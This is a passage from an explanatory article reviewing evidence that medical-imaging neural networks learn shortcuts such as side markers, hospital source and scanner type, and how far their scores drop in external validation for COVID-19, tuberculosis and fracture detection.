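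The network trained on the first dataset did well on its internal test but lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. Measured from the level of guessing (an AUC of 0.50), losing half would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.70. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset gave the same pattern. The two Spanish collections come from the same region but were not similar enough to prevent this. PadChest comes from a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and they cover different periods.

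DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Complex networks might be more prone to learning shortcuts, but the drop was no smaller with a simpler CNN or with a logistic regression on fixed image features. The datasets might also have defined a positive case differently. Most of the GitHub images came from publications and probably showed visible disease, whereas a positive laboratory test was enough for a Spanish image to be labelled positive. The researchers therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop persisted.

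Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the network's score, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted side markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images.

The researchers then trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also changed the side markers and image borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually gave the altered images the opposite label, so the alterations included most of the features the detectors relied on.

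Editing images by hand gave more direct evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative image and measured the change in log-odds, the number z that the sigmoid function converts to a score:

| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 |
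| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

A change of 13.85 would raise a score from 0.001 to 0.999. The researchers tried the shoulder edit because the positive images tended to show the shoulders at the upper border. As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. The published P values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did. Only four patches raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and four had more effect than the shoulders.

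Each edit involved only one image or one pair, so the results show how strongly a marker can affect the score, but not how often it does. Shortcuts may also not account for all of the lost performance, which fell by half, because a new hospital's equipment can also make real signs of disease harder to recognise. But the maps, the generated images and the edits all point to the same features, which is strong evidence that shortcuts caused much of the drop.

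Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) report in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* that a review by Roberts and colleagues found 16 publications that used children's X-rays as controls for COVID-19. A network could do well in such a study by telling children from adults.

### Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

Shortcuts can also arise when every source supplies both diseased and healthy patients. In the data that Zech and colleagues used, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Most Mount Sinai patients were too unwell to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling software there also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

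Because the rates differ so much, the hospital is a good predictor of pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. A rule that scores every Mount Sinai image high and every NIH image low therefore has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.80. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of these, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images, although it uses nothing in the image.

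They compared it with networks trained at one or both hospitals:

| Trained on | AUC, both hospitals pooled | AUC, Mount Sinai only | AUC, NIH only | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a very high AUC on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone. The pooled AUC is higher because it includes many pairs of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and the network can rank those correctly just by recognising the hospital. That doesn't help a doctor, who has to distinguish between patients at the same hospital. Training on both hospitals may still have helped elsewhere, since this network also had the highest AUC on the Indiana images. But those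 included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval for its AUC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

Zech and colleagues then changed only the pneumonia rates. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
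| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates are equal across hospitals, the hospital no longer predicts the label. The network trained on the equal-rate data had the lowest internal AUC but the highest AUC in Indiana. The Indiana results are too uncertain to rank the five networks reliably, but internal AUC clearly rose when the rates were unequal.

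Balancing the sources is therefore a good remedy, if the data allow it. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and his co-author Joseph Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative images. If one source has only positive images and the other only negative ones, no selection of patients can balance them. Training a network to ignore the source does not work in that case either, because an image's source determines its label.

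Disease rates can differ between image sources even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, another CNN correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the scanner difference only when they looked through the images.

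### Contrast and sharpness

A developer can crop out a side marker, but differences in contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, including the lungs. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) devised a way to look for such differences before training a diagnostic network. They divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two random halves, altered the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. No image showed disease, so the networks could learn only the alteration.

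They then applied these detectors to collections of COVID-19 images. If a detector that has learned nothing about COVID-19 can separate the positive images from the negative ones, contrast or sharpness must differ between them. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, the detectors reached AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections compiled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

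To see whether this affected diagnosis, Zhang, Griner and colleagues trained one COVID-19 network on COVIDx and another on images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group. The Henry Ford patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months.

| Training images | Internal AUC | AUC, Wisconsin | AUC, Spain | AUC, US multi-hospital collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
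| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Of the two networks, the one with the perfect internal score did far worse at other hospitals. Kuzinkovas and Clement attributed a similar failure to the size of the training set, but these two training sets were about the same size. The Henry Ford result is encouraging because it shows that networks can learn signs of COVID-19 that carry over to other hospitals.

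The comparison does not prove that contrast and sharpness caused the failure. The detectors show that a shortcut is available, but they don't show that a diagnostic network uses it. COVIDx also differs from the Henry Ford images in other ways.

### Why averaging is unlikely to remove a shortcut

None of these studies tested whether an ensemble relies less on shortcuts than its members do, but their results indirectly suggest that members trained on the same data will tend to learn the same shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap with simpler models. Zhang, Griner and colleagues tried five kinds of network, from an older CNN to a recent transformer, and all five detected altered contrast and sharpness equally well. Each of their detectors was an ensemble of five networks, but these were trained only to detect the alterations. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray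 Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests on four large chest X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of source.

If this inference is right, averaging does not remove errors caused by a shortcut, because the ensemble's members share them. Agreement among the members does not prove that they are right, because they may all be responding to the same side marker. An ensemble could do better if its members were trained on images from different sources, or if some of them received only the lungs, but most small projects train every member on the same images.

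### Scanners and hip fractures

Fracture studies often take all their images from one hospital, which avoids the most extreme kind of confounding. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined the confounding that remains. They used 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai to train models to predict fractures, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital procedure. The scanner model was the easiest to predict, with an AUC of 1.00. The networks predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79, slightly above the 0.78 for fracture.

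These details can reveal which patients doctors already suspected of having a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues tested this by pairing each fractured hip with an unfractured one from a similar patient. If the model recognised fractures directly, it should still have told the two apart.

| How the test patients were matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
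| Also weight for height, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 (interval 0.46 to 0.58) is no better than guessing, so the model seems to have learned which patients get fractures and how the hospital treats them. But the model was weak. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, summarised each with ten numbers from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers. The shrinking and summarising could easily have removed a thin fracture line.

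A hip fracture network by Gale and colleagues in Australia had an AUC of 0.99 both on randomly selected patients and on patients matched in the same way. This network first located the hip joint and then analyzed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It also had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures and more carefully checked labels. Any of these differences could explain the better result, as could matching on fewer patient details. Cropping to the joint at high resolution is still a sensible choice for fractures, because it removes much of the irrelevant image and keeps the fracture visible.

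### Showing the network only the lungs

One way to reduce source information in a chest X-ray is to keep only the lungs and blacken everything else. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) measured how much this removes in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. On a mixed collection of 2,678 images, their networks identified the source with an F1 of 0.93 from whole images and 0.78 from the lungs alone. Even from the lungs alone, the networks recognised images from one source with an F1 of 0.91.

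Restricting the images to the lungs also lowered the best F1 for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83. A developer who looked only at the internal test would reject this step, even though the higher score came partly from text printed on the images. When Teixeira and colleagues used only the lungs, trained on COVID-19 images from one source and tested on those from others, they reached an AUC of 0.9. This is a good result, but the test was not fully independent because some images without COVID-19 came from the same source in both training and testing.

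Tuberculosis researchers face the same problem when they merge collections. Unlike the Shenzhen and Montgomery sets, the much larger TB Portals collection contains only people with tuberculosis. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, combined it with healthy X-rays from a Californian hospital and compared three approaches:

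| Network | Internal F1, average of both classes | AUC on outside images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 on whole images | Above 0.985 | 0.576 |
| DenseNet-121 on the lungs only | 0.955 | 0.667 |
| DenseNet-121 trained to ignore the background | 0.974 | 0.809 |

The third approach uses heatmaps during training. A program passes the network's output backwards through the layers and divides it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it. The result shows how much each pixel influenced the diagnosis. Bassi and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for any influence from outside the lungs:

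loss = (1 − P) × classification loss + P × heatmap penalty

P is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the penalty. Only the training images need an outline of the lungs, so the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Bassi and colleagues tested the method by adding a triangle, circle or square to chest X-rays to reveal the diagnosis. An ordinary network had an average F1 of 0.775 with the shapes, 0.434 without them, and 0.195 when the shapes indicated the wrong diagnosis. The network with the penalty scored 0.775 in all three tests. The penalty is the most convincing of the lung-based remedies, although the evidence comes from its inventors. It cannot remove shortcuts inside the lungs, such as contrast, and the network's average F1 for tuberculosis fell from 0.974 on internal test images to 0.738 on the outside images.

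Heatmaps are less reliable for certifying a finished network than for exposing a fault, such as reliance on a side marker. They show which part of an image affected the score, but not which property of that part, so a map that highlights the lungs could reflect either disease or contrast and is only weak evidence that the network is sound. Bassi and colleagues also warn that training a network to produce clean maps with Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, can hide the background's influence without removing it. Haynes and colleagues cite a comparison in which networks with sensible maps did not always do well on new data.

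### Pretraining on chest X-rays

Haynes and colleagues at Robert Gordon University tested whether pretraining on chest X-rays makes networks less likely to rely on shortcuts. Their main dataset, typical of those used in 2020, combined 184 COVID-19 images from the GitHub collection with 5,000 negative images from a Californian hospital. The negative images were at most 500 pixels wide or high, while the COVID-19 images measured up to 3,500, so a network could tell the sources apart by sharpness alone.

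They tested each network on outside images and also covered the lungs in the internal test images with a black box. A network that can still find COVID-19 with the lungs covered must be using something else. The table shows four of their six networks:

| Network | Internal AUC | Internal AUC, lungs covered | AUC, hospitals in several countries | AUC, hospital in Granada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet, a widely cited early design | 1.000 | 0.842 | 0.552 | 0.510 |
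| DenseNet-121, ImageNet pretraining | 0.946 | 0.877 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| DenseNet-121, also pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.453 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on chest X-rays and other COVID-19 images | 0.881 | 0.614 | 0.825 | 0.772 |

The ImageNet network hardly relied on the lungs. Its AUC was 0.917 with a random part of the image covered, and only 0.04 lower with the lungs covered instead. In the same comparison, the last network's AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.614, which suggests that it relied much more on the lungs.

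Haynes and colleagues conclude that chest pretraining makes performance more stable across datasets. For the third network, the stronger evidence is its results at other hospitals, which were 0.17 to 0.20 above those of the ImageNet network. Its stability is weak evidence because its internal AUC was only 0.629 and had little room to fall. The fourth network performed best at other hospitals, but it had also been trained on more than 3,000 additional COVID-19 images, so its results cannot be attributed entirely to pretraining on general chest X-rays.

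Any small team could easily test its network on X-rays with the lungs covered, even without images from another hospital. This test would have immediately raised doubts about DarkCovidNet's perfect score.

### Shortcuts that also work at other hospitals

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so testing on outside images does not always expose them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in both of their datasets. The beam direction can be informative because very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, from the front. If this is common practice across hospitals, a network that recognises bedside X-rays will seem to recognise severe disease at all of them. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 explained only a minority of their networks' performance.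 That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of that performance came from shortcuts that work across hospitals.

A network can learn to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show one. A network that relies on drains could do well at any hospital that treats the condition. But Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a drain yet, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing the network separately on untreated patients would reveal the problem.

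Badgeley and colleagues argue that a system working entirely on its own can benefit from information about the patient or the hospital, and adding such details to their hip images raised the AUC for fracture from 0.78 to 0.91. But a doctor who combines the network's score with the patient's age and recent fall, without knowing that the score already reflects them, counts the same evidence twice. In a simulation of this, treating the score and the patient's details as independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that accounted for their overlap and 0.79 for the patient's details alone.

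## What testing at other hospitals shows

External validation can expose many of the shortcuts that raise a network's score on an internal test. It can also show how well the network performs with sicker patients, another make of scanner or a different mix of diseases. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such differences between training and use.

### Later patients, other hospitals and other kinds of patient

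The easiest new test set to collect comes from later patients at the hospital that supplied the training images. It shows whether a network keeps performing well as things change over time, such as when the hospital gets a new scanner or a new form of a disease appears. But much at the hospital stays the same, including the style of its side markers and the way its radiologists write reports, so a network that relies on such features will still do well.

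A second hospital differs from the first in its machines, image processing, patient positioning and reasons for taking X-rays, so if the score falls, the test alone does not show which difference was responsible. The disease may also look different in another country. HIV, for example, can alter the signs of tuberculosis on a chest X-ray, and scars from an earlier infection can resemble a new infection.

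Testing a network on a different type of patient can be more demanding than testing it at a different hospital. Developers who test a fracture network only on obvious breaks learn little about how it handles subtle ones, even if the images come from many hospitals. A hospital that trains a network for its own use mainly needs to test it on its own later patients, including the difficult ones, while a company that sells a network to many hospitals also needs to test it at other hospitals.

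### What a sound external test requires

Before testing on external images, the developers should freeze everything that affects the result, including the weights, image preparation, the rule for combining an ensemble's members, and the threshold. If they adjust any of these after seeing the scores, the external images become a validation set. This happened to some extent when the tuberculosis ensemble trained on Shenzhen images was chosen for its F1 score on Montgomery images.

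Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) followed this rule closely in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. They tested 12 commercial products on X-rays from a national survey in South Africa, without retraining any of them. They gave the developers only four image files, to check compatibility, and left those files out of the test.

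The patients should be consecutive, meaning everyone who qualified during a set period, because picking clear examples makes the test too easy. The South African study is weaker on this point. It included 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and a random sample of 516 without it, all from a group that had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. Survey participants with neither did not give sputum, so the study misses any tuberculosis among them, and the products' reported sensitivities are probably too high. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues expect the specificities to be too high as well, but this is less certain because healthy people with normal X-rays should be easy to classify correctly.

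The reference standard, which determines who has the disease, should not depend on the network or, ideally, on the X-ray. For tuberculosis it is usually a laboratory test of sputum, but one sample can miss the disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 people in South Africa who lived with a tuberculosis patient. The software flagged some people whose routine sputum test was negative, and more than 30% of them were later diagnosed with tuberculosis, either through more thorough sputum tests or during the following years. A study that relied on the routine test would have counted these cases as false positives. Some of these people may have fallen ill only after the X-ray, so some of the flags may have been wrong at the time.

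A test also needs enough people with the disease. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 confirmed cases, and even a large collection of X-rays may contain fewer. Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, tested software on X-rays of 38,961 people from a mobile screening programme, and only 87 of them had tuberculosis.

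### How far scores usually fall

The broadest evidence comes from Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. They reviewed 83 studies, published between 2015 and April 2021, that reported both internal and external results for a total of 86 algorithms. The studies used various measures, which the reviewers compared on a scale from 0 to 1:

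| Change from the internal to the external test | Algorithms | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 | 81% |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 ("modest") | 42 | 49% |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 ("substantial") | 21 | 24% |

If moving to a new source made no difference, about half of the scores would fall and half would rise by chance, so it would be extremely unlikely for 70 out of 86 to fall. But some of the decrease could occur even if the hospitals did not differ, because developers often choose the version with the best internal score, and that score is partly luck.

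About half of the algorithms in the review lost less than 0.05 or nothing, which gives some grounds for optimism. But the real losses may be larger, because developers whose network failed at other hospitals have less reason to publish. Yu and colleagues list this publication bias among the review's limitations. They also found no study characteristic that predicted the size of the drop, so a developer can't rule out a large one in advance based on the study's design or the body part imaged.

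Rafferty and Rajan found much larger drops when they trained seven CNNs on each of four large chest X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. They covered five abnormalities plus the label "no finding", chose thresholds on validation images from the training collection, and kept them fixed. These are the averages for one network, ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14:

| Test images | AUC | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
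|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 (internal) | 0.914 | 0.758 | 0.808 | 0.755 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.882 | 0.321 | 0.982 | 0.175 |
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 0.664 | 0.286 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.538 | 0.332 | 0.921 | 0.275 |

On PadChest, the network ranked patients almost as well as before, but its F1 fell by more than half because it raised far too many false alarms. On MIMIC-CXR, it flagged nearly every image for every label. The article's table gives a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 for this test. The text swaps the two values, but only the table is consistent with the reported F1, since flagging every image for every label would give an F1 of about 0.26 on this collection and missing almost every case would give one close to 0.

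F1 can also fall when the network's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, F1 is 0.84 if half the patients have the disease and 0.43 if 5% do. About 5% of the ChestX-ray14 images in this study showed a collapsed lung, compared with only 0.2% of the PadChest images. If a tenth of the images were set aside for testing, the PadChest test set would have included about five cases, yet collapsed lung counts for a sixth of the average. The sharp fall in specificity is therefore better evidence of failure than the fall in F1.

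The AUCs on the Stanford images are also surprisingly low. All seven networks trained on ChestX-ray14 scored between 0.48 and 0.54. But Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also trained a CNN on ChestX-ray14 and measured an average AUC of 0.824 on Stanford images, down from 0.857 on internal ones. They used somewhat different findings, and their Stanford labels came from radiologists instead of software. Noisy labels lower a measured AUC, but probably not from 0.82 to 0.5, so the way the images or labels were prepared may also have contributed. The near-chance results are therefore not good evidence of how such networks typically perform on Stanford images.

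### Why AUC can hold while decisions fail

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a decision depends on which side of the threshold each score falls. Suppose a network gives these scores to three diseased and three healthy people at each of two hospitals, and the images at the second hospital happen to halve every score:

| | Diseased | Healthy | AUC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 |
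|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Second hospital | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

The network still ranks every diseased person above every healthy one, but it misses everyone who is diseased. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make every decision correct again. If the scores had risen instead, the network would have flagged healthy people, as ResNet50 did on PadChest.

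Chapagai and colleagues observed almost exactly this failure. With thresholds chosen on ChestX-ray14 images, their CNN's sensitivity for fluid in the lung tissue was 42% at the original hospital but 0.8% (one of 121 patients) at Stanford, where its AUC for the same finding was still 0.83.

Scores can differ between sites even when they use the same software for the same purpose. *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* compared two independent tuberculosis test sets and found that people without the disease scored higher in one than in the other. It concluded that a separate threshold for each site might improve performance. Choosing a threshold takes far less data than retraining the network, but it requires some labelled X-rays from local patients, and it cannot improve how well the scores rank patients with the disease above those without it.

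### Tuberculosis

In an early study by Sathitratanacheewin and colleagues, a tuberculosis network had an AUC of 0.85 on images from its own collection and 0.70 on images from elsewhere. *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* (Karki, Kantipudi and colleagues, 2022) cites this result and also reports weaker performance on outside images for the harder task of detecting drug-resistant tuberculosis.

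Karki and colleagues trained a CNN to distinguish drug-resistant tuberculosis from the ordinary kind. It reached an AUC of 0.85 in cross-validation on X-rays from several countries, but only 0.65 on 236 X-rays from Belarus, which they had kept out of training. Ordinary cross-validation did not reveal this drop because it mixed the countries, so the network was tested on images from countries it had trained on. A network of the same design identified an X-ray's country of origin 86% of the time, and the internal AUC stayed above 0.60 even on severely corrupted images. Both results suggest that the network had learned something about where the images came from.

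Developers with images from several hospitals can copy this approach without giving up any data, by leaving out one whole hospital in each round of cross-validation instead of a random fifth of the patients.

The commercial products in the South African survey did much better than these research networks. Lunit had the highest AUC, 0.902 (95% interval 0.879 to 0.926), and nine of the 12 products were above 0.84. But thresholds from earlier evaluations of the same versions worked badly:

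| Product | Threshold in an earlier evaluation | Sensitivity there | Sensitivity in South Africa | Threshold for about 90% in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 50 (out of 100) | About 90% | 64% | 3 |
| CAD4TB | 46 (out of 100) | Above 95% | 66% | 3 |
| qXR | 0.441 | Above 95% | 83% | 0.18 |
| InferRead | 0.538 | Above 95% | 76% | 0.26 |

With a threshold of 50, CAD4TB would have missed about 93 of the 258 people with tuberculosis. With a threshold of 3, it would have missed 26, but would also have flagged 44% of those without the disease.

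The last three rows use thresholds from *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, a 2021 study in which 72% of the people were 55 or older and fewer than 1% had HIV. In South Africa, 40% were 55 or older and at least 18% had HIV. Differences like these could easily shift the scores. The 2021 study also found that most products did worse in people with a history of tuberculosis, and that the X-ray equipment affected some products' performance.

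Past tuberculosis had a large effect in South Africa too. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR correctly classified as negative 87% of healthy people without a history of the disease, but only 37% of those with one. A clinic with many former tuberculosis patients would therefore see far more false positives than expected from qXR's overall specificity.

Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, used 1,890 local X-rays, 289 of them from people with tuberculosis, to choose a threshold at which the algorithm's sensitivity matched the World Health Organization's target. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it guarantees the match on those X-rays. A second group of local patients is needed to test whether the sensitivity holds.

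### COVID-19

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, tried to remove obvious shortcuts before testing. They chose COVID-19 collections that were as close to the original hospital files as possible, cropped the images to the area around the lungs, and compared COVID-19 with other pneumonia instead of healthy lungs. They then trained a pretrained ResNet50 on one source for each diagnosis:

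| COVID-19 images for training | Other pneumonia images for training | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannover, Germany | US National Institutes of Health | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region, Spain | Valencia region, Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing. In pairs of one patient with COVID-19 and one without, the network gave the higher score to the patient without it 62% of the time. If the network had learned only faint signs of disease, the AUC would have been around 0.5. The reversed ranking suggests that it relied on features of the image source that were associated with the opposite diagnosis in the new images. Taking images for both diagnoses from one region helped, but the network still lost most of its internal performance.

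Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that some shortcuts carry over to new sources. The Spanish-trained network correctly labelled 88% of images from a hospital in Arkansas, and the German-trained one only 68%. These figures are hard to interpret because every patient in the Arkansas collection had COVID-19, so a program that labelled every image "COVID-19" would have scored 100%.

As a remedy, Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained the first network further on 160 images from two new sources, and its accuracy on those sources improved. But all 80 COVID-19 images came from Spain and all 80 pneumonia images came from Stanford, so the network could have improved just by learning to tell the two sources apart. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that it learned medically relevant features. A better experiment would have taken half of the images for each diagnosis from each source.

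A two-centre study in Spain separated the effect of the hospital from that of the X-ray machine. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a pretrained VGG16 on 300 images from a Fujifilm machine in Santander. They tested it on four sets of 94 images, half of them showing COVID-19:

| Test images | Loss of AUC compared with the internal test |
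|---|---|
| Second hospital, same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335, down to guessing |

The Fujifilm and Carestream machines convert radiation to brightness on a logarithmic scale, while the General Electric machine uses a linear one. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues identify this difference as the main obstacle. This is plausible, but the machines also differ in other image processing, and the patients were not the same. The size of the losses is also uncertain because each set had only 94 images, and the interval for the first loss runs from 0.045 to 0.154.

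Even so, the gap between two machines at the second hospital was larger than the gap between the two hospitals with the same machine. A description of an external test should therefore include the machine as well as the hospital. A network that passes at a hospital could fail there after the radiology department replaces its machine.

### Fractures

Research on wrist fractures shows how much the type of patient matters within one hospital. In *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble called DeepWrist on 3,873 X-rays from Oulu University Hospital in Finland. For each of the two X-ray views, DeepWrist averages the outputs of five networks, each trained with a different fifth of the training patients left out.

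They tested it on 207 routine emergency patients and on 105 patients whose X-rays had left doctors unsure enough to order a CT scan. The CT scan served as the reference standard for the second group and found fractures in 20 of them. DeepWrist's AUC was 0.99 on the routine cases and 0.84 (interval 0.72 to 0.93) on the hard ones. The doctors' results fell as well:

| Reader | Routine: sensitivity | Routine: specificity | Hard: sensitivity | Hard: specificity |
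|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWrist | 97% | 87% | 60% | 92% |
| Radiologist 1 | 100% | 97% | 40% | 95% |
| Radiologist 2 | 99% | 100% | 40% | 96% |
| Primary care doctor 1 | 99% | 73% | 50% | 80% |
| Primary care doctor 2 | 92% | 97% | 60% | 64% |

On the hard cases, DeepWrist found 12 of the 20 fractures and each radiologist found 8. This small difference does not show that DeepWrist is better. The hard cases were included because doctors could not settle them from the X-ray, which puts human readers at a disadvantage. The comparison on routine cases favours the two radiologists, because their own agreed readings were used as the correct answers.

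When Raisuddin and colleagues pooled both groups, the AUC was 0.97. Reported alone, that figure would have hidden the fact that the ensemble missed 8 of the 20 hardest fractures. They also tested whether disagreement within an ensemble could warn of a hard case, but the spread of nine networks' predictions separated hard cases from routine ones with an AUC of only 0.62.

Few fracture studies test their networks on X-rays from other hospitals. *AI for detection, classification and prediction of loss of alignment* (Oude Nijhuis, Dankelman and colleagues, 2024) lists external validation for six of 18 wrist fracture studies. In one of these, by Blüthgen and colleagues, two networks trained on 524 X-rays had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96 on the internal test and 0.87 and 0.89 on the external one. In another, by Lindsey and colleagues, a network trained on 31,490 X-rays did slightly better on the external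 test (0.975) than on the internal one (0.967). More training data may have helped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

The largest fracture system here is also an ensemble. It averages ten CNNs and covers 16 parts of the body. In *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs*, Jones, Sharma and colleagues (2020) used 715,343 X-rays from 15 US hospitals and outpatient centres, about 500 times the number of ankle views Kitamura and colleagues had for training. Orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists marked the fractures by hand.

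On 16,019 new X-rays, each read by three specialists, the system had an AUC of 0.974 (interval 0.971 to 0.977), a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 81.3%. Jones and colleagues had set a threshold for each body part beforehand, aiming for a sensitivity of 92.5%, and overall sensitivity on the new X-rays exceeded that target. The AUC varied widely by body part, from 0.888 for feet to 0.996 for knees.

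This is a much stronger test than 80 ankles from one hospital, but it is not a true external validation, because the test X-rays came from two health systems that had also supplied training images. For one of them, the test X-rays came from a separate, possibly later, six-month period, so the result shows some stability over time. Jones and colleagues call for tests in other health systems. A developer with a few hundred images cannot assume that a small ensemble would do as well in such a test, even if its internal score is similar.

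### Can a heatmap warn of an error?

If a network makes different errors at each hospital, doctors would benefit from a warning when it makes one. Developers often offer saliency maps for this purpose, assuming that a doctor will notice when the network relies on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether these maps help at a new hospital. They used a CNN and a transformer trained on ChestX-ray14, and examined 303,768 decisions by each on images from the original hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

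For each decision, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the map's total weight inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the weight, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. They then calculated how often a correct positive result had a higher enrichment than a false one, and did the same for the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. The figures for the CNN are below, where 0.5 means no better than guessing:

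| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

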